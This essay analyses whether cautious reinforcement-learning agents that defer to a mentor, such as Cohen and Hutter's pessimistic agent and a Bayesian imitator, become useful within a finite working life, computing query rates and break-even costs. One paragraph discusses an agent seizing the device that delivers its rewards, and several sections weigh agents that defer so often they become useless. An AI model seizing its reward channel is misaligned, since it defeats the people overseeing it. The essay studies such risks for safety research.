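# Do Vanishing Query Rates and Pessimism Costs Make Cautious Agents Useful in Finite Time?

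## Cautious agents, mentors and what it means for a cost to vanish

A cautious agent is an AI system that relies on a worst-case estimate, or lets a trusted overseer decide, when it is unsure what an action will do. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. A cautious agent passes up better actions when it keeps to familiar ones, and it takes up somebody's time when it asks for help. For several such agents, researchers have proved that the rate of asking falls toward zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as its overseer. But many of these proofs concern an infinite future, and people use an agent for months or years.

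### Planning for the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that assigns a degree of belief to each of many world-models, or hypotheses about how the world works. Before acting, it drops the least credible world-models and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across the rest.

For example, suppose an agent gives 70% of its belief to a world-model in which an untried action earns 0.9 per decision, 27% to one in which it earns 0.1, and 3% to one in which it earns nothing. A familiar action earns 0.6 in all three. The untried action has the higher average, 0.657, so an ordinary reward-maximizer takes it. A pessimistic agent that considers only the most probable models needed to cover 95% of its belief uses the 70% and 27% models. The untried action earns only 0.1 in the worse of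 these, so the agent stays with the familiar one. If the 70% model is correct, the agent loses 0.3 on every decision and never discovers this, because it never tries the other action.

Cohen and Hutter add a mentor for this reason. The mentor is a human or a known-safe policy (a rule for picking actions). The mentor picks the agent's next action on request, and each request is called a query.

An agent can also rely on a mentor without planning for the worst. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent acts on its own when it can establish that an action is safe, and otherwise delegates to the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines pessimism with mentors. Its agent treats a huge loss as possible even though the real rewards never fall below zero. Once the agent is doing well, trying something new therefore risks a huge loss for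 little gain, as it sees things. A mentor takes over at random moments and whenever the agent's forecast of its future rewards drops too low.

A query in this sense is a form of deferral rather than a clarifying question. The taxonomy in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates deferral, where someone else decides, from clarification, where the agent asks for information and keeps control.

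### Why trial and error fails where there are traps

Trial and error works only if the learner can recover from its errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them, and it cannot undo its choice, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result.

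Kosoy makes the same point with a pair of worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions swap roles. Every algorithm does badly in at least one of these worlds. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* has an older version of the example, in which the agent's first output sends it to heaven or to hell.

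A state like Hell is a trap, meaning that the agent can never recover the reward it loses there. Most performance guarantees in reinforcement learning assume either that the environment contains no traps or that the agent returns to its starting point after each episode. Kosoy objects that neither assumption is acceptable for a spaceship or a surgical operation that no simulator reproduces faithfully, and adds that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent whose design guarantees that it becomes optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The result assumes that the true environment offers no route to near-maximal reward forever, and it holds because such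 an agent has to try everything to be sure of missing nothing.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs only one query to a mentor who knows the way. Without a mentor, the agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with this option, which always yields a safe reward of zero. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would yield a higher reward.

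### Horizon, regret and belief

The horizon, T, is the number of decisions over which the agent is evaluated. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns over those decisions than a benchmark. The benchmark is usually the mentor, though Kosoy uses the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and agent from the same state, let each make T decisions, and define regret as the gap between their expected total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the agent goes to Hell, where it is 0, the regret is T − 1.

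Other authors compare the agent with what the benchmark could still achieve from the agent's present position, so the agent isn't penalized for having entered a trap. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines optimality in the limit this way and acknowledges that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell still counts as optimal, since no policy would do better from there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends taking such optimality "with a grain of salt", because it gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps. Cohen and Hutter also compare the agent with its mentor from the agent's present position, and they use a separate safety theorem to address how the agent avoids bad positions.

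The agent's model class is the set of hypotheses, about the world or about the mentor, that it can consider. The prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and the posterior is the weight afterwards. The agent gets the posterior from the prior using Bayes' rule, which means multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1.

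A small prior on the truth delays learning. Suppose the truth starts at 1% against a single rival at 99%, and every observation is twice as probable under the truth. After seven observations, the odds have moved from 1:99 to 128:99, and the truth is more probable than its rival. If the truth starts at one in a million, this takes twenty observations, and if it starts at zero, it never happens. Theorems about these agents therefore usually assume realizability, which means that the truth is in the model class. For Plaut and colleagues, the truth is the mentor's policy, and the assumption does not imply that the mentor is any good.

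### What "vanishing" can mean

The query rate is the share of decisions up to a given time that were queries. Authors who write that queries vanish may mean quite different things.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of a single agent making a query at step t goes to zero as t grows. Their result does not give a step by which the probability falls below any particular level, and that step may differ between environments.

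Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of queries is sublinear in the horizon T, meaning that the query rate (the number of queries divided by T) goes to zero as T grows. Their algorithm takes T as an input and sets its parameters to match, so the theorem compares agents built for longer and longer horizons. (Standard techniques can remove the need to know T.) Each agent makes some of its queries with a constant probability per step, and that constant is lower for agents built for longer horizons. The query rate can therefore vanish in this sense without any one agent asking less over time. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) also require that a single sublinear function of T bound the expected number of queries for every payoff function and every mentor that the setting allows.

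If the query probability goes to zero step by step, the expected query rate also goes to zero, but the converse is false. An agent that queries at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 queries in its first million decisions, yet its query probability returns to 1 at every power of two.

We cannot tell from either statement about a limit what happens within a working life. For that, we need a numerical bound, such as at most N queries by time T. Even a numerical bound can be vacuous, as a bound of a million queries in a thousand steps would be. A bound that grows in proportion to √T is not enough without the constant of proportionality, which could be 2 or 2 billion. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, explains that theorists settle for limits because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment, so no single date suits every case.

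A million decisions makes a reasonable test. At one decision a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, it takes a little over eight years. The table gives the expected number of queries over that span for five agents, each of which has a query probability that goes to zero. (Where a formula exceeds 1 at the very start, the agent simply asks.)

| Probability of asking at step t | Queries in the first million decisions | Query rate over the million |
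|---|---|---|
| 1/t | about 14 | 0.0014% |
| 1/√t | about 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 1/t^(1/3) | about 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/ln t | about 79,000 | 7.9% |
| 1 for the first 10^12 steps, then 0 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The agent in the bottom row satisfies the same limit statement as the others. It makes only finitely many queries over an infinite lifetime, so in one respect it looks better than the 1/t agent, which never stops querying. But at one decision per second, the bottom-row agent would keep querying for about 32,000 years.

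Ebtekar and Cohen use the cube-root schedule to decide at random when a mentor takes over from the agent. Each takeover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) decisions, where the discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a takeover near the millionth decision lasts about 230 decisions, and the agent acts alone for only about 100 decisions between takeovers. The mentor is then making roughly 70% of the decisions, although the probability of starting a takeover at any given step is 1%. With γ = 0.9, the mentor's share is about 19%. Both shares eventually go to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen set the schedule for a theorem about regret, and a designer with a deadline might choose another, but these figures show why one has to count the mentor's decisions as well as the takeovers.

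### When an agent pays for itself

How low must the query rate be? Suppose that each decision the agent makes alone saves s minutes of human work. Suppose also that each query costs c minutes more than the same decision would have taken without the agent, because the mentor has to stop other work and read into the case. Over T decisions with query rate q, the agent saves (1 − q)Ts minutes and costs qTc minutes. It comes out ahead when (1 − q)s is greater than qc, which rearranges to

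q < s / (s + c).

The right-hand side is the break-even query rate. With s = 1 and c = 5 it is one in six.

If each query takes five minutes, the 1/t agent is ahead after 23 decisions, the 1/√t agent after about 125 and the 1/ln t agent after about 1,400. The agent that asks about each of its first 10^12 decisions needs 6 × 10^12 decisions to break even. If every decision the mentor makes also takes the full five minutes, an agent on Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule starts to gain only when the mentor's current share of decisions falls below one in six, which with γ = 0.99 takes some seven billion decisions. That assumption is probably too harsh, since a mentor who takes over for a whole stretch is interrupted only once.

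The result is sensitive to c. If a query takes an hour of a specialist's time, so that c = 60, the break-even rate falls to one in 61, or about 1.6%. The 1/√t agent then needs about 15,000 decisions, still a modest number, while the 1/ln t agent needs more than 10^26.

If pessimism wastes d minutes on each decision an agent makes alone, the agent saves s − d minutes on each instead of s, and the break-even query rate falls to (s − d)/(s − d + c). With s = 1, c = 5 and d = 0.5, the agent breaks even when it asks once in eleven decisions. If d reaches s, it can't save time overall, however seldom it asks.

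This counts only time, not the harm that a good query prevents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* includes that harm in its rule for a single decision, which is to defer when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. The two tests can conflict, because an agent might ask on 30% of its decisions, with every query justified by the rule, and still take more of the mentor's time than it saves. The operator might accept that where a single mistake leads into a trap, but would do better without the agent for routine work.

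*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes theorems about learning in the limit as "often too weak to be useful from a practical point", and notes that a system's lifetime is in practice always finite. A cautious agent incurs a transient cost, the total it loses to queries and caution before its limiting behaviour sets in. For a given mentor, task and horizon, the question is whether the agent gets below break-even early enough to recover that cost in its remaining lifetime.

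## Theorems about the limit: what they promise and what they leave open

Cohen and Hutter's theorems about their pessimistic agent assume very little. The environment may change over time, contain traps and never return to an earlier state. It only has to belong to a countable model class, meaning one whose members can be put in a list, even an endless one. All the environments that a computer program can simulate can be listed this way. The mentor's policy must also belong to a countable set. Because the theorems are so general, they give no time by which the agent will become useful.

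### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent keeps two posteriors, one over world-models and one over mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor picks actions. It updates its beliefs about the world after every step, but its beliefs about the mentor only after a query, because that is the only time it sees the mentor pick an action.

The agent's top models are its most credible world-models, taken in order until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β (95% in the earlier example). A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest expected discounted reward it earns in any top model. Values are scaled so that earning 0.6 at every step is worth 0.6. If the agent acts alone, it follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

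To decide whether to query, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and computes what the mentor would earn if both were correct. It queries if those earnings exceed its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing that amount uniformly between 0 and 2, so a gap of 0.3 leads to a query 15% of the time.

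In the earlier example, the untried action earns 0.9 in the 70% model, and the best pessimistic value is the familiar action's 0.6. Suppose the agent gives even odds to an adventurous mentor, who always takes the untried action, and a cautious one, who always takes the familiar action. The agent queries on about 5% of decisions, because it must draw the adventurous mentor (50%), the 70% model (70%), and a random amount below 0.3 (15%). If the mentor then takes the untried action and earns 0.9, the agent discards the other models and takes that action itself from then on. If the mentor takes the familiar action, the agent discards its model of the adventurous mentor, never queries again, and earns 0.6 forever, even if the 70% model is correct.

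Under one override, the zero condition, the agent queries with certainty if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. This happens, for instance, when one of the top models is a world in which the agent can never earn reward again. Cohen and Hutter require real rewards to stay above some small positive amount. The agent's worst-case estimate of its own policy's value then eventually rises above 0, and the zero condition occurs only finitely often.

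Nobody can run this procedure exactly with a rich model class. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) adds that the agent needs more efficient methods for measuring uncertainty.

### Why no date comes out of the proof

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, both of which hold with probability 1. Corollary 6 is that the difference between the value of the agent's own policy and the value of the mentor's policy from the same position has a lower limit of at least 0, so any shortfall against the mentor tends to zero. Corollary 7 is that the query probability also tends to zero, as described earlier.

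The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that, at infinitely many steps, following the mentor looks better than the agent's own policy by some fixed margin, according to a world-model and mentor-model that never lose all their weight. At each of these steps the agent has some chance of drawing that pair and querying, so for any k it will query for k steps in a row infinitely often. From these runs, all its top models come to predict correctly what happens when the mentor acts for k steps. If the mentor's advantage appeared within those k steps, the agent's own policy would already include it, so the advantage must begin later. This holds for every k. But because the agent discounts future rewards, an advantage that begins k steps away is worth at most γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. For a large enough k this is less than the supposed margin, which is a contradiction.

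To get a time bound from this argument, we would need to know when the top models come to agree with the truth and how low the weights of the two hypotheses ever fall. Cohen and Hutter show that the agreement comes eventually and that the weights stay above 0, but they don't give a number for either.

Guessing values for the constants gives a vacuous bound. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.07, the argument requires runs of 349 queries. Even if both weights never fall below one half, the proof's lower bound on the probability of such a run is about 10^−1013. The agent may well learn far faster than this bound suggests, since the proof only requires the probability to be positive.

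Cohen and Hutter acknowledge the gap: "Ideally, we would have finite bounds instead of merely asymptotic results." In 2020, they knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in fully general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. They add that traps make regret bounds impossible in such environments. Kosoy's regret bound, which they cite, relies on a finite set of models and a simpler kind of environment.

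### Safety from the first step

The safety theorem is quite different, because it covers the agent's whole lifetime. Let E be an event that has not happened yet. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own, except with probability at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, μ. The constant c_E is the prior weight of another world-model, μ_E, divided by w(μ), so c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. The model μ_E matches the true environment until E happens, and every reward is 0 from then on. The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, but a program within certain limits on time and memory must be able to recognize E, so that the model class contains μ_E.

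Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at each step and their ratio stays at c_E. The weight of the truth can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls to one hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and the same holds for any other fraction. If it doesn't fall that far and β is close enough to 1, μ_E keeps enough weight to stay among the top models. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a value of 0, queries.

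β may need to be very close to 1. A common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. If the shortest description of μ_E is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, its prior weight is 2^−100. To keep the risk to 1%, 1 − β must then be near 8 × 10^−33.

The table gives the same calculation for other priors. Its last column gives the number of observations after which a false rival's weight is below 1 − β and the agent can ignore it, assuming that the rival starts at even odds with the truth and that every observation is twice as probable under the truth.

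| Prior weight of μ_E | 1 − β for a 1% risk | Observations needed to drop a false rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−4 | 14 |
| 1 in a million | 10^−8 | 27 |
| 2^−100 | 8 × 10^−33 | 107 |
| 2^−1000 | 9 × 10^−304 | 1,007 |

An extreme β is thus less of a problem than it looks, as long as the evidence distinguishes the truth from its rivals. Even if each observation is only 1% more probable under the truth than under a rival, the agent in the third row needs about 7,400 observations, not 10^32. The problem comes from rivals such as μ_E, which no observation can separate from the truth until E happens.

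### How long so cautious an agent keeps asking

In the 2020 post announcing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism people could be confident was safe. Rohin Shah went further in his reply, a draft for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He wrote that such an agent may end up always deferring to the mentor, which would make it useless.

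Taken literally, this conflicts with Corollary 7, under which the query probability goes to 0 for every β below 1, but it could easily be true over an agent's working life. Shah's summary also errs in the agent's favor by claiming that it makes only finitely many queries. Cohen and Hutter prove this only for queries triggered by the zero condition.

The safety theorem can be applied to a trivial event, the arrival of step n. In the matching environment μ_E, all reward stops at step n regardless of anyone's actions. The agent cannot prevent step n from arriving, so the only way it can respect the precedent is to have the mentor choose the action at that step. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of safety is therefore also a lower bound on the probability of a query at step n.

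Suppose that the true environment has a prior weight of 2^−50, and that the model in which reward stops at step n has 1/n² of that weight. A designer wants at most a 1% risk for every event whose μ_E has a weight of at least 2^−100, and so sets 1 − β near 8 × 10^−33. The step-n model meets that threshold until n reaches 2^25, or about 33.5 million. At every step until then, the agent queries with a probability of at least 99%. At the earlier working pace of one decision a minute, those steps take about 280 years.

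A different prior would give a different figure. The designer could also leave such models out, since Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem only requires the class to contain μ_E for the events of concern. But the designer would then have to specify those events, and avoiding that requirement was much of the theorem's appeal.

Cohen and Hutter address the small value of w(μ) by letting the mentor take the first N actions and using the posterior after this training as the new prior, so the truth could start with a large weight. If training raises that weight from 2^−50 to one half, the designer in the example can relax 1 − β to about 4 × 10^−18 and still cover the same events. But this doesn't reduce the 33.5 million steps. Training leaves c_E unchanged, so the step-n model still has 1/n² of the truth's weight and meets the relaxed threshold until n = 2^25.

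A designer could instead accept a lower β. Cohen guesses that values much lower than the theorem requires would stop an agent from taking control of the device that delivers its rewards. A moderately pessimistic agent would still take seriously the ordinary hypothesis that its rewards depend on whether its operators are satisfied, and under that hypothesis a takeover would earn it little reward. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform a human mentor by exploiting patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain but that people miss, which they think happens very often. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem does not support them. At β = 0.99, its bound is vacuous for every event whose μ_E has a prior weight of 1% or less.

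### The gap that need not close

Corollary 6 shows that the gap between the agent and its mentor closes, but the gap between the agent and the best possible policy may never close.

Suppose that an untried action would earn 0.9 where the familiar one earns 0.6, and that the mentor never takes the untried action. Let E be the event that somebody takes it, and let μ_E have 1% of the truth's weight. After long experience, the truth has a weight of 97% and μ_E has 0.97%. An agent with β = 0.95 considers only the truth and takes the better action. An agent with β = 0.995 has to include μ_E and stays with the familiar action. More experience of the familiar action will not change this, because the ratio between the two weights stays fixed. Over a million decisions, the second agent gives up 300,000 units of reward, yet its regret against the mentor is zero. A single demonstration by the mentor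 would refute μ_E and let the agent take the better action.

The agent can nevertheless beat its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's coin-flip example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, for an average of 3/4. They prove that, for any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half, so it earns more than the mentor on average.

The reason is discounting. If the agent alternated between tails and heads, its value just before each tails would be slightly below 3/4, because the better reward would always come one step late. In the limit, the agent must perform at the mentor's level from every position, which rules this out, so a surplus of heads must follow before long. The proof guarantees only a tiny surplus. Heads makes up at least 50.07% of actions in the long run with γ = 0.99, and at least about 51% with γ = 0.9. The agent probably does much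 better, since it only has to notice that heads gives more reward, but again the theorem gives no time bound.

### Why not aim for the best policy?

Asymptotic optimality is a stronger aim than matching a mentor. It requires an agent to become optimal in every computable environment, though a weaker version requires this only on average over time. Pursuing this aim ends in the agent's destruction or incapacity, and the proof by Cohen and colleagues mirrors the argument for pessimism.

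For any course of action the agent has tried only a few times, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever once the agent tries it again. An agent that never did so would fall far short of the best policy in that environment. Since the guarantee covers every computable environment, the agent has to keep trying everything forever. If one course of action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%. The agent survives only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself.

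The imagined heaven in this proof has the same logical role as the imagined disaster in μ_E, since no observation refutes either one until somebody acts. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test all such possibilities. A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the testing to its mentor and may miss the best policy as a result. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and accepted that he might be missing out.

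This is also a limit theorem, so it gives no time by which destruction occurs, and an asymptotically optimal agent might work well for decades first. If the lack of a time bound is a reason to discount the pessimistic agent's usefulness, it is also a reason to discount this danger.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When it acts alone, it maximizes expected reward over all its beliefs rather than planning for the worst. Its probability of deferring depends on expected information gain, which is how much it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor takes over for one step, two steps and so on. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If its deferral probability kept returning to some fixed level above 0, it would learn an infinite amount. The probability therefore goes to 0, and Mentee's performance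 approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

The proof gives an explicit bound. Let ρ be the part of the deferral probability that comes from looking one step ahead. The expected sum of ρ² over Mentee's whole lifetime is at most ηH/(2w), where η is a constant that the designer sets, H is the entropy of the prior (a measure of the initial uncertainty), and w is the joint prior weight of the true environment and the true mentor-model. With η = 0.1, H = 100 and w = 2^−100, ρ exceeds 10% on at most about 6 × 10^32 steps in expectation, which is too large a bound to be useful over any working life. The bound depends mainly on w, and raising w to one in a thousand lowers it to 500,000 steps. The corresponding bounds for looking further ahead are weaker because they involve higher powers of ρ.

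Mentee has no overall safety guarantee. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still generalize badly and destroy itself while acting alone.

### An older quarrel about the long run

Philosophers debated guarantees of this kind long before anyone designed such agents. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach proposed a defence of induction that does not require induction to be reliable. His "straight rule" uses the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If 800 of 1,000 people who ate a death cap mushroom died, the estimate is 80%. These estimates eventually converge to the long-run frequency if one exists, and if none exists, no method can find it, so Reichenbach concluded that we lose nothing by following the rule.

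Briesen's *In Defence of Science* reviews the objections. Several critics, including Wesley Salmon and Brian Skyrms, pointed out that after any number of observations the estimate may still be as wrong as possible. Suppose nobody dies from eating a death cap after the first 1,000 cases. The long-run frequency of death is then 0, but the straight rule's estimate stays at 1% or above until the 80,000th case.

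Another objection is that countless other rules converge too, because convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour before it. Someone who answers "zero" to every question for the first trillion observations, and follows the straight rule afterwards, will also find every long-run frequency. An agent that asks its mentor a trillion times and then stops is in the same position.

Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods lead to the truth, accepts that an inquirer can reach the right answer without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who assumes that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up. The ornithologist is sure to settle on the right answer eventually, but may never be certain of having done so. The operator of a cautious agent is in a similar position,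 since a month without queries does not establish that the transient cost is over.

Briesen does not think that relying on the long run is fatal. The straight rule will still find the frequency if there is one to find, and we don't know whether it has done so because science is open-ended. Reichenbach himself introduced a "practical limit" in reply, meaning a frequency that settles within the observations people can make. This helps, but it is an extra assumption about the world. The equivalent for a cautious agent would be to assume that it can learn its environment in time.

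Other replies try to exclude the rival rules. Briesen argues that they are more complex and succeed only because they gradually turn into the straight rule. Salmon's *On Vindicating Induction* defends the straight rule by also requiring that the estimates for all possible outcomes add up to 1 and that they not depend on the language used to describe the outcomes. The person who answers "zero" for a trillion observations fails the first requirement, because the estimates for dying and surviving add up to 0. But neither requirement forces a rule to converge quickly. The philosopher Cory Juhl examined what follows from requiring speed as well as convergence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers goals beyond long-run reliability.

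Reichenbach could also appeal to necessity. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he observes that we have to choose some means to our ends, and that we choose by induction even when we turn a steering wheel. Briesen concedes that the defence needs this appeal, since in a disorderly world a person who could suspend judgement might do better than one who follows the rule. The appeal is much weaker for a cautious agent, because its operator can usually leave the work to the mentor instead. The operator needs to know how soon the agent would do better than that.

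## Query and error bounds for Bayesian learners

Numerical bounds exist for agents that attempt less than the pessimistic agent, which has to learn how the world works before it can plan. An imitator only has to learn how its mentor chooses, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves what it describes as the first finite error bounds for such an agent in general environments. Kosoy's agent does pursue reward, but only with finitely many world states and hypotheses. We can check whether both sets of bounds are small enough to be useful within a working life.

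### An imitator that underestimates

Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator keeps a posterior over models of the mentor and updates it only after a query. At each step it forms a top set of credible models. A model is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as credible as itself, where α is a small number the designer picks. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the remaining probability.

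Suppose two models are in the top set. Under one, the mentor books a train with probability 70% and a flight with probability 30%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 60%. The imitator books a train with probability 40%, books a flight with probability 30%, and queries with the remaining 30%. If a third model under which the mentor never books trains joins the set, the query probability rises to 70%. If all the models in the set agree exactly, the imitator doesn't query.

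The imitator applies the pessimistic agent's worst-case rule to the mentor's choices instead of to rewards. As long as the mentor's true policy is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor is to take it.

Cohen and colleagues assume very little else. The environment never has to reset, and the mentor's policy can be random and depend on the entire history, as long as it belongs to a countable model class. But the imitator can outperform its mentor only by luck. The benefit is limited to saving the mentor's time, so the imitator's usefulness depends almost entirely on the number of queries it makes.

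### The bound on cubed query probabilities

Let θ be the imitator's query probability at a given step, |A| the number of available actions, and w the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. Theorem 1 is that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole infinite lifetime is at most

S = |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12).

This result applies to one agent with a fixed α, not to a series of agents built for longer and longer horizons. The imitator may keep querying forever, but it must query less and less because the sum is finite. For example, the expected number of steps on which θ is at least 10% is at most 1,000 × S.

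The query probabilities are cubed because the imitator sees the mentor's choice only when it queries. If it saw the choice at every step, the proof would bound the sum of squared query probabilities. Since it queries with probability θ, each squared term gains another factor of θ.

The factor α^−3 arises because the proof first bounds the prediction errors of a weighted average of the leading models, and then the errors of each model in the top set. A model may hold as little as a share α of the average, so its error can be roughly 1/α times larger, and squaring that error gives a factor of α^−2. The top set can contain up to 1/α models, so adding up their errors gives the remaining factor of 1/α.

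The term 24/w is also large. A learner that predicts with the average of all its models makes errors that total roughly ln(1/w), while one that relies on its single most credible model can make errors that total on the order of 1/w. With half a million equally weighted models, the first total is about 13 and the second about 500,000. Cohen and colleagues note that their bound resembles the larger one. They call their route to the proof "fairly circuitous" and do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

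### Why α must be smaller than the prior weight of the truth

A large α would make S small. But the imitator is only trustworthy while the mentor's true policy stays in the top set. By Theorem 2, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which guarantees nothing if α is at least w. To keep the risk of losing the true policy to at most 1%, the designer needs α = w/100.

Substituting that value gives S ≈ 24 × 10^6 × |A| / w^4. One factor of 1/w appears directly in the bound, and the other three come from α, which has to shrink along with w. Halving w therefore multiplies S by 16. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, each extra bit needed to describe the mentor makes S 16 times larger.

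The designer also has to guess w, because a designer who knew which model was true would not need an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w but give no general method for estimating w.

### From cubes to a number of queries

A ceiling on the expected number of queries by time T follows in two steps. The cube of an average is never more than the average of the cubes. By Theorem 1, the average of θ³ over the first T steps is at most S/T in expectation, so the average query probability is at most (S/T)^(1/3). Multiplying by T gives the ceiling:

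expected queries by time T ≤ T^(2/3) · S^(1/3).

The ceiling is vacuous until T exceeds S, because only then is it below T. The agent needs S/q³ decisions to bring the guaranteed query rate down to q. For the break-even rate of one in six from the earlier example, that is 216 × S decisions.

Tightening this step would require a stronger theorem, because an agent that queried with constant probability (S/T)^(1/3) for T steps and then stopped querying would satisfy Theorem 1 exactly and reach the ceiling.

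| Case | Risk of losing the truth | S | Decisions until the ceiling reaches one query in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.05 | 10% | 960,000 | 2 × 10^8 |
| 17 actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.005 | 1% | 8 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 17 actions, w = 1/531,441, α = w/100 | 1% | 3 × 10^31 | 7 × 10^33 |
| 17 actions, w = 1/531,441, α = 10^−14 | 5 in a billion | 2 × 10^50 | 5 × 10^52 |

The top row is close to the easiest case for learning, with the true hypothesis starting at even odds, two actions, and a designer who tolerates a 10% risk. At one decision a minute during working hours, the upper bound is vacuous for the first eight years and takes about 1,700 years to reach the break-even rate. But if there is only one rival hypothesis, and every observation is twice as probable under the true one, about five queries are enough to drop the rival.

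### Three fussy clients

The bottom row of the table describes an example that Cohen and colleagues programmed and ran. The mentor handles client relations at an expensive travel agency with three clients. At each step, the first client needs a restaurant for the evening with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise, the mentor has nothing to do. The mentor answers a request by telling the restaurant team, yes or no, whether the place should have plenty of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and be suitable for Instagram.

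For each client and each feature, the mentor chooses "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are twelve of these unknown probabilities, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 mentor-models. The 17 actions are doing nothing and the 16 combinations of instructions. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other pattern of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits at the first restaurant without one.

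With α = 10^−14, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run, give or take about 53, over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client ever quit. That is 1.5% of all steps, but this figure understates how often the imitator queried when clients needed something, because on most steps no client needed anything and every model agreed on doing nothing. The imitator queried on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run where clients needed a recommendation.

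By the earlier calculation, this imitator is useful. If a recommendation takes the mentor one minute and each query takes five extra minutes, the agency saves about 156 hours over the run. If each query takes an extra hour, the agency loses about 290 hours. In that case, it would break even after about 30,000 recommendations if the imitator made no more queries.

The proven upper bound for the same 32,768-step run is about 6 × 10^19 queries. The measured number of queries is smaller by a factor of about 10^17.

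### Why the bound is so far off

A rough calculation shows how easy the example is. If the mentor chooses a feature a third of the time, but would choose it two thirds of the time under the rival hypothesis, each "no" halves the rival's weight relative to the truth and each "yes" doubles it. Since "no" is twice as common, the rival's relative weight halves once every three queries on average. To fall to 10^−14 it needs about 47 halvings, or roughly 140 queries per client and 420 for three clients. The real figure should be somewhat higher, because the slowest of a client's features determines when the questions stop. The measured average was 487.

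So the imitator does not have to search through half a million models one by one. It answers twelve small questions, and each query provides evidence on four of them. For most realistic mentors, the problem would not divide into small questions so neatly.

The same calculation shows how many more queries a more cautious agent needs in this example. Making α a thousand times smaller requires ten more halvings, and so about 30 more queries per client, while the ceiling becomes a thousand times higher.

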